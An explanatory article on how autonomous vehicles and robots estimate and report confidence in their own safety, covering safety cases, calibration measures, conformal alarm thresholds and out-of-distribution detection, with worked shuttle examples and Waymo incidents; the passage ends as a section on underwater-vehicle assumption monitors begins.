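# How autonomous systems estimate and report confidence in their own safety during operation

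## What does it mean for a system to be confident that it is operating safely?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its situation and acts without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind; others include robots that inspect nuclear stores and underwater vehicles that follow pipelines. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough, based on tests, mathematical proofs and engineering judgement. Once in service, it may meet weather and traffic that the tests didn't cover. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses "static assurance" for the evidence and argument that developers produce before service, and "dynamic assurance" for checking during operation that the system still meets its safety requirements.

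Dynamic assurance needs estimates of how likely the system is to stay safe, which engineers call confidence. This confidence is an output rather than a feeling, usually a number between 0 and 1 that people can later compare with what happened. Engineers use the word for at least four different quantities, and one can be high while another is close to zero.

One hypothetical example is a small driverless shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital at up to 25 km/h, and runs into fog one November morning. In a real case, at about six in the morning on 11 April 2023, several cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, pulled over in dense fog in San Francisco and held up traffic until the fog began to clear, according to the National Center for Mobility Management's *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog* (2023). Highways News' *Driverless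 cars stop in San Francisco's fog* adds that five cars stopped, one of them straddling the centre lane.

### The safety case and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Many authors call it an assurance case. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) uses an industry definition, a "set of auditable claims, arguments, and evidence". Real safety cases are long, and the paper mentions a preliminary one for surveillance on airport surfaces that already filled 200 pages.

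A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, point out that the claim people really want, that the system is adequately safe, is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. So the writers of a case break it into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can settle. One branch of the shuttle's case might run like this:

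- Claim: if a pedestrian steps onto the route, the shuttle stops before reaching them.
- Argument: from 25 km/h the shuttle needs about 12 m to stop, of which 3.5 m pass in the half-second before the brakes bite and 8 m under braking. The detector finds pedestrians at 40 m or more, which leaves ample room.
- Evidence: brake tests with a full load, and 2,000 track trials in which the detector found a dummy at 40 m or more 1,996 times.

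All 2,000 trials took place in clear air. A regulator can accept that if the shuttle stays out of fog, so the approval specifies an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which the system may operate. For the shuttle, these are its one route, its top speed and a visibility of at least 60 m. If fog cuts the detector's range to 10 m, the safety argument fails because the range is less than the required 12 m, even though every part of the shuttle works as well as before.

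The missing fog trials are a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, evidence or reasoning. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give reasons to doubt it. The missing fog trials undercut the claim about pedestrians, whereas a log of the shuttle hitting a dummy would rebut it.

Fog is also a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a component was trained or tested and those in which it now operates. Distribution shift overlaps with leaving the operational design domain, but it can also happen inside the domain. People define the domain in terms they can check, such as visibility and speed, whereas a neural network may be sensitive to things nobody thought to write down. For example, if the shuttle's detector was trained on summer pictures and the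 hospital's visitors now wear dark winter coats, the detector is under distribution shift even though the shuttle is inside its approved domain.

An autonomous system can meet conditions that its approval did not adequately account for. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The car had the relevant information but its response was too weak. The same day, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 vehicles with the driverless system, to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded fast road. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused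 traffic jams, as Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. It paused again five days later because storms were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The range of conditions in which a system operates can also expand. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), for example, lists fog among the conditions its cars could handle by October 2025.

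Sivakumar and colleagues quote a rule from the literature that people must assure a system's safety again when its operating context changes. That might take months for a new braking system, but fog arrives in minutes, so something on board has to detect it. A run-time monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and gives a verdict or a number about its condition. Bloomfield and colleagues divide their monitors into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the shuttle, these could be a visibility estimate, a self-check of the sensors and a speed check.

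Regulators now expect some of this. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, and built them around the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers also have to monitor and report real-world performance after deployment, as described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In March Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs. If approval rests on an argument, its assumptions need watching for as long as the vehicle is on the road. (One common way to do that is to attach a measured threshold, a safety performance indicator,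 to a claim.)

### Four quantities with one name

Prediction confidence is the estimated probability that the current run will stay safe for a stated period ahead. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses the most recent images from small, camera-steered racing cars to estimate the probability that a car stays on the track for the next *k* frames. For the shuttle, it might be the probability of getting through the next ten seconds without touching anything.

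Assumption confidence is the estimated probability that the assumptions behind a safety proof currently hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a mathematical proof that a vehicle is safe, given assumptions about where it starts, how it moves and how its sensors behave. The proof no longer guarantees safety if those assumptions are false, and redoing it during operation takes too much computation, so monitors estimate assumption confidence instead.

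The proof establishes that the vehicle is safe if the assumptions hold, but not whether it is safe if they fail. Assumption confidence can therefore be low while prediction confidence is high. When the shuttle creeps through the fog at 5 km/h along a fenced lane, for example, the visibility assumption is almost certainly false, but the passengers are almost certainly safe because the shuttle can stop within about a metre. The reverse combination should be impossible, because if the assumptions guarantee safety, then safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. A prediction confidence of 0.6 alongside an assumption confidence of 0.95 therefore means that one of the monitors is wrong or that the proof doesn't cover the danger at hand, such as a cyclist riding out of a side path when the proof covers only pedestrians.

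Claim confidence is the degree of support that the evidence gives to a claim in the safety case. It ordinarily changes when people learn something new, not from moment to moment as the shuttle drives. Bloomfield and colleagues let an assessor attach a confidence to a claim and then adjust it for the doubts that defeaters raise. They call the calculation "very much a research topic" and expect that in many situations the result will be a word such as "adequate" rather than a number. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose tracking a score for every claim during operation and reopening a claim for review when its score drops below a threshold such as 0.95. This is only a design so far, as their demonstration on a nuclear inspection robot covers the stage before deployment.

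Failure-rate confidence is the probability that a system's long-run failure rate is below a stated bound, say one injury per million kilometres. It depends heavily on how far the system has travelled. Suppose a shuttle has covered 20,000 km without injuring anyone. A shuttle with an injury rate ten times the bound would also injure no one over that distance 82% of the time, so the record is weak evidence that the shuttle meets the bound.

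The table compares the four. The claim is the one about stopping for pedestrians within the approved domain, and the bound is one injury per million kilometres.

| Situation | Prediction confidence | Assumption confidence | Claim confidence | Failure-rate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning, empty road, first week of service | high | high | high | low |
| Fog, creeping at 5 km/h in a fenced lane, first week | high | low | high | low |
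| Clear day, first week, cyclist appears from a side path the proof left out | low | high | high | low |
| Clear day after ten million km without injury; an audit finds that the brake tests used a different model of brake | high | high | low | high |

The shuttle in the last row has an excellent record, but its safety case has a gap. The engineers would be right to fix the gap, because the record is evidence of safety only in the conditions where the shuttle has operated.

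Translating one kind of confidence into another can also mislead. If a shuttle has a prediction confidence of 0.999 that it will touch nothing in each ten-second window, and the windows are independent, its probability of getting through an hour without contact is 0.999 to the power 360, or about 0.70. At that rate, it would touch something roughly every three hours.

### Chance and ignorance

Each of these numbers mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. For example, someone may step off the kerb in the next ten seconds. Ten years of records would show how often people do that, but not whether this person will. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more study would remove it. Nobody has tested the shuttle's detector in fog, for instance, so it might find 95% of pedestrians at 10 m, or 20%. A week of trials would measure the rate.

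A single output of 0.99 doesn't show how much of the remaining 1% is chance and how much is ignorance, and the difference matters when there is more than one vehicle. Suppose twenty shuttles are running on a foggy morning, each with a 1% probability of failing to detect someone. If that 1% is chance, independent for each vehicle, there is an 18% probability that at least one fails, and all twenty practically never fail together. If the 1% is instead ignorance about whether this model of detector works in this kind of fog, there is a 99% probability that none fail and a 1% probability that all twenty fail that morning. The average doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the expected number of failures is 0.2 in both.

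Abeywickrama and colleagues assign a separate monitor to each kind of uncertainty. Assumption monitors typically handle uncertainty due to chance, such as noise and gaps in the data, while confidence monitors help with uncertainty due to ignorance, meaning risks that are discovered only in operation. This division seems too neat. Fog, for example, violates a written assumption, so an assumption monitor should detect it, but the danger comes largely from ignorance of how the detector will behave.

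### Calibration

A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. As Mao and colleagues put it, events forecast with probability *p* should occur in about a fraction *p* of cases. Testing this takes many outcomes. A single outcome can't show whether a monitor's 0.9 is reliable, because an event with a probability of 0.9 fails to happen one time in ten.

Ruchkin and colleagues define two measures of the failure to agree that matter most here. Write *m* for the monitor's output and *A* for the event whose probability it estimates. The expected calibration error is the average distance between the two:

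$$ECE = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Pr(A \mid m) - m|\,\big]$$

It treats a reading that is too high and one that is too low alike. They therefore introduced a one-sided measure, the conservative calibration error, which looks for the worst overconfidence anywhere on the scale:

$$CCE = \max_{p}\,\big[\,p - \Pr(A \mid m = p)\,\big]$$

A monitor with a *CCE* of zero or less is conservative: at no level does its output exceed the true frequency. In practice one sorts the readings into bins, usually ten, and compares the average reading in bin *k* (conf) with the fraction of cases in which the event occurred (occ). With *n* readings in the bin and *N* in all,

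$$ECE \approx \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,|occ_k - conf_k| \qquad CCE \approx \max_{k}\,(conf_k - occ_k)$$

Over one autumn, the shuttle's monitor made 1,000 estimates of the probability that visibility was at least 60 m, and a roadside meter measured the actual visibility.

| Output | Readings | Average output | Times visibility was good | Observed frequency | Output minus frequency | Contribution to *ECE* |
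|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 20 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 20 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 20 | 0.35 | 9 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 20 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 60 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.015 |
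| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 150 | 0.75 | +0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 460 | 0.92 | +0.03 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.06, which looks respectable. The conservative error is 0.15, from the row for 0.7 to 0.8. The bottom row is arguably the worrying one, although its gap is small, because the shuttle drives at full speed on those readings. An average output of 0.95 implies bad visibility in 25 of the 500 readings, but it occurred in 40, or 60% more. The closer a system's confidence gets to 1, the more such a gap matters and the more data it takes to detect, and this need for data becomes a serious obstacle when failures are rare.

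Good calibration doesn't make a monitor informative. Visibility was good in 750 of the 1,000 cases, so a monitor that always gave 0.75 would score zero on both errors, but it would be useless because it would give the same number in sunshine and in fog. A calibration result also applies only to the mix of conditions in which it was measured. In a foggier month, with good visibility only 40% of the time, the same monitor would be overconfident by 0.35. Mao and colleagues describe a similar failure in learned predictors. Their software forecasts future camera images and then judges whether those images show a safe situation. Small errors in the forecasts compound, the images drift away from the training data, and the judgements lose their calibration.

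### The price of each mistake

Ruchkin and colleagues justify a one-sided measure on the grounds that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". The shuttle slows down unnecessarily if its confidence in its assumptions is too low, but drives at 25 km/h in fog with 10 m of visibility if its confidence is too high. One-sided error can also be bounded under fewer conditions. They proved that if a set of assumptions is enough to guarantee safety, a monitor that overstates the probability of those assumptions by at most *e* also overstates the probability of safety by at most *e*. Bounding the two-sided error requires further conditions, including that a vehicle whose assumptions have failed will probably come to harm. The shuttle does not meet this condition when it moves slowly along its fenced lane.

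Making a confidence estimate more cautious can make it less accurate. In one of their case studies, on an underwater vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues multiplied the outputs of two monitors and got an average conservative error of 0.196 and an expected error of 0.109. Squaring the product lowers every value and so makes the estimate more pessimistic. This reduced the conservative error to −0.038, as desired, but doubled the expected error to 0.218.

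Whether a false alarm is safe depends on where the vehicle is when it reacts. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a burst of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). A commentary at Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to undo if each vehicle is treated as an independent unit. The twenty shuttles in the fog have the same problem, because asking for help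 is a sensible precaution for one vehicle but causes a traffic jam when the whole fleet does it at once.

Underconfidence also creates pressure to loosen the rules. Waymo had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, and after the power cut it began refining them so that its cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. That may well be the right decision. But thresholds will tend to move towards overconfidence, because everyone queuing behind a stopped car can see the disruption it causes, while the dangers of overconfidence stay invisible until there is an accident.

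A monitor that is very good by most standards can still produce mostly false alarms when collisions are rare. Suppose one shuttle trip in 10,000 is heading for a collision, and the monitor raises the alarm on every such trip and on 1% of the others. The attendant at the station would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and would have good reason to expect the real one to be false too.

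## How can a system predict from its sensors whether it will stay safe?

The most direct way to estimate prediction confidence is to learn it from past runs. Engineers record many runs, mark when the vehicle was unsafe, and train a neural network to estimate from the sensor readings how likely the vehicle is to be unsafe a short time later. This method doesn't require equations of motion or proofs, but it does require many runs that went wrong, so engineers do much of this work in simulators and on toy cars.

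### From camera images to a probability

Mao and colleagues study vehicles whose controller is itself a neural network that turns images into commands. At step *i*, their predictor receives the last *m* images and the commands that went with them. The newest image shows where the car is, perhaps close to the edge of the track. Older images reveal its speed and direction, and the commands show whether it has begun to steer into the bend. The output is an estimate of

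$$P\big(\varphi(x_{i+k}) = 1 \mid y_{i-m+1}, \dots, y_i\big)$$

where the *y* are images, *x* is the true state of the vehicle *k* frames later, and φ equals 1 if that state is safe. Images rarely settle the true state (a single picture doesn't show speed, for example), so even an ideal predictor would output a probability instead of a yes or no.

The formula is weaker than the stated goal of staying on the track for the next *k* frames because it covers only the last frame. A car that leaves the track at frame 20 and returns by frame 50 counts as safe at frame 60. This hardly matters in a racing game, but on the shuttle, hitting someone and then driving on would count as safe unless the engineers marked every frame after the first violation as unsafe.

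There are two ways to build the predictor. In the direct design, one model uses past images to predict whether the system will stay safe. In the composite design, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers (32 in the standard version), a forecaster predicts the lists for future images, and an evaluator classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. The encoder and forecaster form a world model, a learned simulator of what the sensors will show next.

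Splitting the job between a forecaster and an evaluator should help at long horizons, because a direct network has to learn how the car moves and what counts as unsafe at the same time. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin pointed out in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, that a direct network also needs complete retraining for every new horizon. However, every error the forecaster makes carries over to the evaluator.

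They tried both designs on three systems:

- a simulated racing car, which is safe while it is on the track
- a simulated cart that balances a pole, which is safe while the pole leans by no more than 6 degrees
- Donkey Cars, which are small physical cars with a camera, safe while they keep to the right-hand lane

The racing car alone supplied 240,000 training samples. For the Donkey Cars, people spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 images. Recorded traffic would have been more realistic, but it contains very few safety violations to learn from.

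The table compares a plain direct network with the composite predictor that did best on the racing car. The F1 score combines two things: how many of the "safe" labels were right, and how many of the safe cases got that label. A missed danger is an unsafe case that the predictor labelled safe. (Mao and colleagues call this a false positive, which most other authors use for the opposite mistake.)

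| System and horizon | F1, direct | F1, composite | Missed dangers, direct | Missed dangers, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 frames | 88.0% | 94.6% | 27% | 18% |
| Racing car, 180 frames | 73.8% | 79.0% | 54% | 36% |
| Cart pole, 10 frames | 99.7% | 98.7% | 8% | 4% |
| Cart pole, 30 frames | 95.2% | 88.2% | 34% | 28% |
| Donkey Car, 30 frames | 89.0% | 88.2% | 26% | 32% |
| Donkey Car, 90 frames | 77.2% | 77.2% | 43% | 42% |

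Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors perform better at long horizons, but their figures support this less broadly than they suggest. On the racing car, the composite predictor in the table was clearly better, but the other three composite designs had lower F1 scores than the direct network at 180 frames. On the physical cars, composite and direct prediction performed about equally at 90 frames. The better argument for forecasting is that it missed fewer dangers on the racing car. At 180 frames, the composite designs missed 34% to 36% of them, while the direct ones missed 43% to 54%.

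None of these long-horizon numbers is good. If half of all cases are safe, a predictor that always outputs "safe" has an F1 score of 67%, so 74% is only a small improvement over that baseline.

A label also loses information, because 51% and 99% both become "safe". So Mao and colleagues convert the network's raw output into a probability by comparing it with outcomes on separate data. If the car was safe in 80% of the cases with a raw output near 0.95, the corrected output is 0.80. On the racing car at 180 frames, this correction cut the direct network's expected calibration error from 0.139 to 0.009. On the Donkey Cars at 90 frames, the error fell from 0.280 to 0.075, though two other designs stayed above 0.2 after correction.

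They infer that probabilities suit such unpredictable vehicles better than labels do. That seems right, but vague probabilities can still have a low calibration error. The Brier score penalises vagueness. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a predictor that outputs 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The direct network scored 0.216 on the Donkey Cars at 90 frames after correction, so its probabilities, though roughly right on average, contained little information about any particular moment.

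Calibration also depends on the share of unsafe cases in the data. In 2023, Mao and colleagues resampled both their training and their test data so that half of the cases were unsafe. This makes sense in training, because a network that sees almost nothing but safe cases can do well by outputting "safe" every time. But if engineers calibrate a predictor on such a mix and then use it where one case in a thousand is unsafe, an output of 99% danger would correspond to an actual probability of about 9%.

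### When the forecast goes wrong

Forecast images are blurred and distorted, and some of the racing car forecasts had inverted colours. On 500 heavily distorted racing car forecasts, an evaluator trained on clean images labelled 53% of the unsafe cases as safe.

Mao and colleagues' remedy works on one image at a time and needs no labels. The software makes several altered copies of the image, for instance by rotating it, shifting it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's outputs over them. It then adjusts the evaluator's weights by one small step to move the average away from 0.5, and classifies the image with the adjusted weights. Missed dangers on distorted images fell from 53% to 7% on the racing car, from 22% to 17% on the cart pole and from 18% to 9% on the Donkey Cars. However, the F1 score on normal images dropped slightly (from 99.6% to 97.1% on the racing car).

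These large gains are in accuracy. The published comparison doesn't cover calibration, which the adjustment could easily harm because it makes the evaluator more decisive whether or not it is right. The adjustment also deals only with distortions that the forecaster introduces. Mao and colleagues expect the predictor's output to become less certain when a car is in a truly new situation, but it is doubtful whether a system can rely on that.

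Their predictors also take the controller as given. In several robotics papers from 2026, the forecast also uses the robot's next action, so an alarm can come before the robot moves. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a failure score for the current image with a forecast of the proposed action's outcome. *Foresight* (2026) computes its failure score from the internal features of a video world model and compares it with a threshold that changes during the task. *WAtcher* (2026) compares the risks of several candidate actions, using a component trained on hazards from actual executions.

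All of these depend on the world model being right about the dangerous cases in particular. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives an example in which a robot pours rice. A world model that used only camera images could represent a spill once it had happened, but it underestimated the probability of failure for many pours that ended in spills. Calibrating the alarm threshold removed the over-optimism but made the controller pessimistic, because a stricter threshold can't supply information that the camera never captured.

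A system can also measure its forecasting errors during operation. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the software compares its forecasts with later sensor readings and adapts its safety filter to the difference. On a robot arm, this method had the fewest failures of those compared and a similar success rate. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving world-model predictions a larger role in an agent's decisions did not steadily improve safety.

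### Setting the alarm with conformal prediction

Any such predictor needs a threshold for triggering an alarm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that threshold using data held out from training.

Suppose the shuttle's predictor outputs a danger score from 0 to 100, and its engineers want the alarm to miss at most 10% of dangerous runs. They take 19 held-out runs that ended in danger and look up the score two seconds before each one went wrong. In order, the scores are:

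12, 31, 38, 44, 47, 52, 55, 58, 61, 63, 66, 70, 72, 75, 79, 83, 88, 91, 96

If nothing distinguishes a twentieth dangerous run from the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the twenty places in the ranking. The probability that it takes one of the two lowest places is 2/20, or 10%. The engineers therefore set the alarm to go off at scores of 31 or higher, since 31 is the second-lowest score on the list. The alarm misses a dangerous run only if the run scores below 31, which has a probability of at most 10%.

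In general, with *N* held-out dangerous runs and a tolerated miss rate ε, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is ε(*N* + 1) rounded down, and

$$\Pr(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{the run is dangerous}) \;\le\; \frac{k}{N+1} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

If *k* is zero, the alarm has to sound all the time. With 19 runs, this happens for any target below 5%. The only condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old runs and the new one must be equally likely. Independent runs from the same source satisfy it, but 19 runs from a clear summer and a twentieth from a foggy November do not.

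The method's guarantee holds however poor the score is. This is its great attraction, but it also means that even a useless predictor can meet the target. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* with a robot that picks up objects. With a good score and a 5% target, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised a false alarm on 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the system still met its targets, but only by raising the alarm on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. A better-informed score can make false alarms rare. In recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, where the score came from the predicted distance to other road users, the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

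The 10% is an average over all kinds of dangerous run, so the guarantee doesn't apply to each kind separately. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. A method that is always right about the large group and always wrong about the small one is right 90% of the time. Similarly, the shuttle's alarm could catch every danger in daylight and none at dusk. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each group, but they have to know which groups matter and have enough dangerous runs from each.

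The 10% miss rate is also an average over the different sets of 19 runs that could have been chosen. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this variation, the shuttle's engineers have about a one in twelve chance of getting an alarm that misses more than 20% of dangers. With 1,000 held-out cases and the same target, the actual miss rate would typically lie between 8% and 12%.

Misses can also happen at the same time, as they might for the twenty shuttles in the fog. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one near-collision, but that the guarantee may be less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

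Mao and colleagues use the same ranking argument to put an error margin on their probabilities. They sort predictions into bins, draw many batches from each bin, and measure the gap in each batch between the average prediction and the share of safe outcomes. They then set the margin wide enough to cover 95% of the gaps. It averaged 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart pole and 0.06 for the Donkey Cars, and covered 96% to 99% of the gaps in test data. A reading of 0.90 ± 0.06 describes a batch of predictions near 0.90, so the true probability at one moment could still be 0.5 if higher probabilities at other moments keep the batch average within the margin.

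### A warning system for test pilots

Test pilots fly abrupt manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, so they need a clear signal for when to abort. Feldman, Harp and colleagues built such a signal and tested it in simulation in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025). The pilot applies rudder in one direction for a second, then in the other direction for a second. The flight becomes unsafe when the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the signal has to come at least 0.25 seconds before that.

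The designers first simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft parameters until 50 of them had become unsafe. In flight, the monitor then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the last three sets of measurements, 0.05 seconds apart. Each contains the sideslip angle, roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration and the positions of the two control surfaces.
2. A linear formula, fitted to safe flights, predicts the same six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
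3. The monitor measures how far this prediction lies from the nearest example in the unsafe flights and from the nearest one in the safe flights. Its score is the first squared distance minus the second, so a low score means danger.
4. It ranks the score against those of the 50 unsafe flights and shows the pilot the result as a number between 0 and 1.

A reading of 0.3 means that about 30% of the unsafe simulated flights looked less dangerous a quarter of a second before they broke the limit than this flight does now. A pilot who accepts a 10% miss rate therefore aborts when the reading reaches 0.1. The reading is not the probability that this flight will break the limit, which also depends on how often safe flights produce such a reading and how common unsafe flights are.

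Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from a fresh set of 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. Its miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. They then compared it with four simpler versions by how often each raised no alarm during safe flights. It beat a version without the prediction step, one that only compressed the measurements, and one that ranked flights by their current sideways acceleration, but not the fourth, which ranked flights by their predicted sideways acceleration.

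When engineers can write the safety limit as a formula, they may as well predict that quantity and skip the search for similar flights. Feldman and colleagues reply that many limits aren't so simple. It may take a long structural calculation, for instance, to find out whether a manoeuvre overstresses the airframe. That is a good reason to want the general method, but they haven't yet tested it on such a limit. A 0.25-second warning is also very short for a human pilot, since people need about that long to react to a simple signal.

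Their monitor checks for danger many times during a flight. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), earlier work by the same group, proves that a guarantee about the miss rate of a single check also holds for whole runs. If an unsafe run had no alarm at all, it had none at its final, unsafe state, which the guarantee covers. However, each additional check is another opportunity for a false alarm. The same paper bounds the overall probability of becoming unsafe without warning by multiplying the miss rate by the share of runs that become unsafe. If one run in 50 becomes unsafe and the alarm misses at most 10% of those, at most one run in 500 becomes unsafe without warning.

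### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Unlike these methods, which all need examples of danger, a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs only examples of normal operation. It measures how much the current input differs from those examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach, which is that neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. One common detector compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Because it learned to do this on familiar scenes, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error serves as an unfamiliarity score.

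Conformal prediction can set the threshold here too, but it then bounds false alarms instead of missed detections. Angelopoulos and Bates rank the scores of normal inputs and choose a threshold that at most, say, 5% of new normal inputs will exceed. This doesn't bound how many strange inputs the detector lets through, let alone how many dangerous ones.

An unfamiliarity score measures how much an input differs from the training data, not how likely harm is. Suppose someone covers half of the stop sign on the shuttle's route with a sunflower poster. The image may look like nothing in the training data, but the shuttle still stops because the stop is on its map. Now suppose a child steps out from between two parked cars on a clear morning. The training data is full of children and parked cars, so the score stays low even though the shuttle has only a second to brake.

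Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how often image classifiers are right on unfamiliar images and wrong on ordinary ones. One network classified 94% of its ordinary test images correctly. When they doubled the images' brightness, it still got 80% right, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. They also used their knowledge of where each image came from to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. In tests with kinds of object that the network had never learned, this detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were on ordinary images. It caught an even smaller share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors.

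A system can even be safer in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drove a physical Donkey Car around an indoor track about 20 metres long. The car was in a safe position in 52.5% of frames from normal runs, 63% from runs in the dark and 71% from runs with a blurred camera. Treating unfamiliarity as danger would have wrongly ranked the dark and blurred runs as less safe than the normal ones.

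What they did instead was use unfamiliarity as a reason to trust the safety predictor less. If *p* is the predictor's output (averaged over slightly altered copies of the image), the corrected value is

$$\tilde{p} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where the sigmoid function undoes the logit, and *T* grows with the unfamiliarity score. With *T* = 1 nothing changes. With *T* = 2, an output of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and as *T* grows further the result approaches 0.5.

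Across darkness, blur, faulty steering and delayed processing, the average calibration error was 0.274 without correction, 0.184 with the best existing method and 0.116 with the paper's method, about the same as on normal runs. The researchers had fitted the correction on other disturbances, such as artificial fog and pixelation, so it worked in conditions not used to fit it. The image score also worked for the steering and delay faults, since a car that steers badly soon drifts into unfamiliar views.

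The experiment also suggests that a predictor's own output may not become less certain in new situations. Using that output to distinguish disturbed runs from normal ones gave a score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the reconstruction error gave 0.83.

The correction raises low outputs as well as lowering high ones, so with *T* = 2 a 5% probability of staying safe becomes 19%, which weakens a justified alarm in an unfamiliar scene. It also cannot restore information the predictor has lost. In the dark, the predictor scored 0.55 on the same scale at telling safe from unsafe positions 50 frames ahead, which is close to guessing. Moving such outputs towards 0.5 makes them better calibrated, but someone still has to decide what the car should do at 0.5.

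*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues that it is more useful to ask whether a new input will make the whole system perform badly than whether the input is new. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) applies this idea in a design where engineers first specify how large a perception error the controller can tolerate, then use an unfamiliarity detector to predict when the error will exceed that bound. A strange stop sign then matters only if it causes a larger perception error than the shuttle's controller can tolerate.

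## How can a system tell whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold?

A safety proof applies as long as its assumptions hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed monitors that estimate whether those assumptions hold right now. Unlike learned predictors, this approach uses what engineers have already proved about the vehicle. The paper treats the resulting estimate, called assumption confidence, as a lower bound on the probability that the mission is on track.

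### A proof about an underwater vehicle

The example is a vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. It uses a side-facing sonar to track the pipeline and a forward-facing sonar to find obstacles. One learned component estimates the distance and size of any obstacle, and another estimates the distance and direction of the pipeline. A neural network turns these estimates into steering commands.

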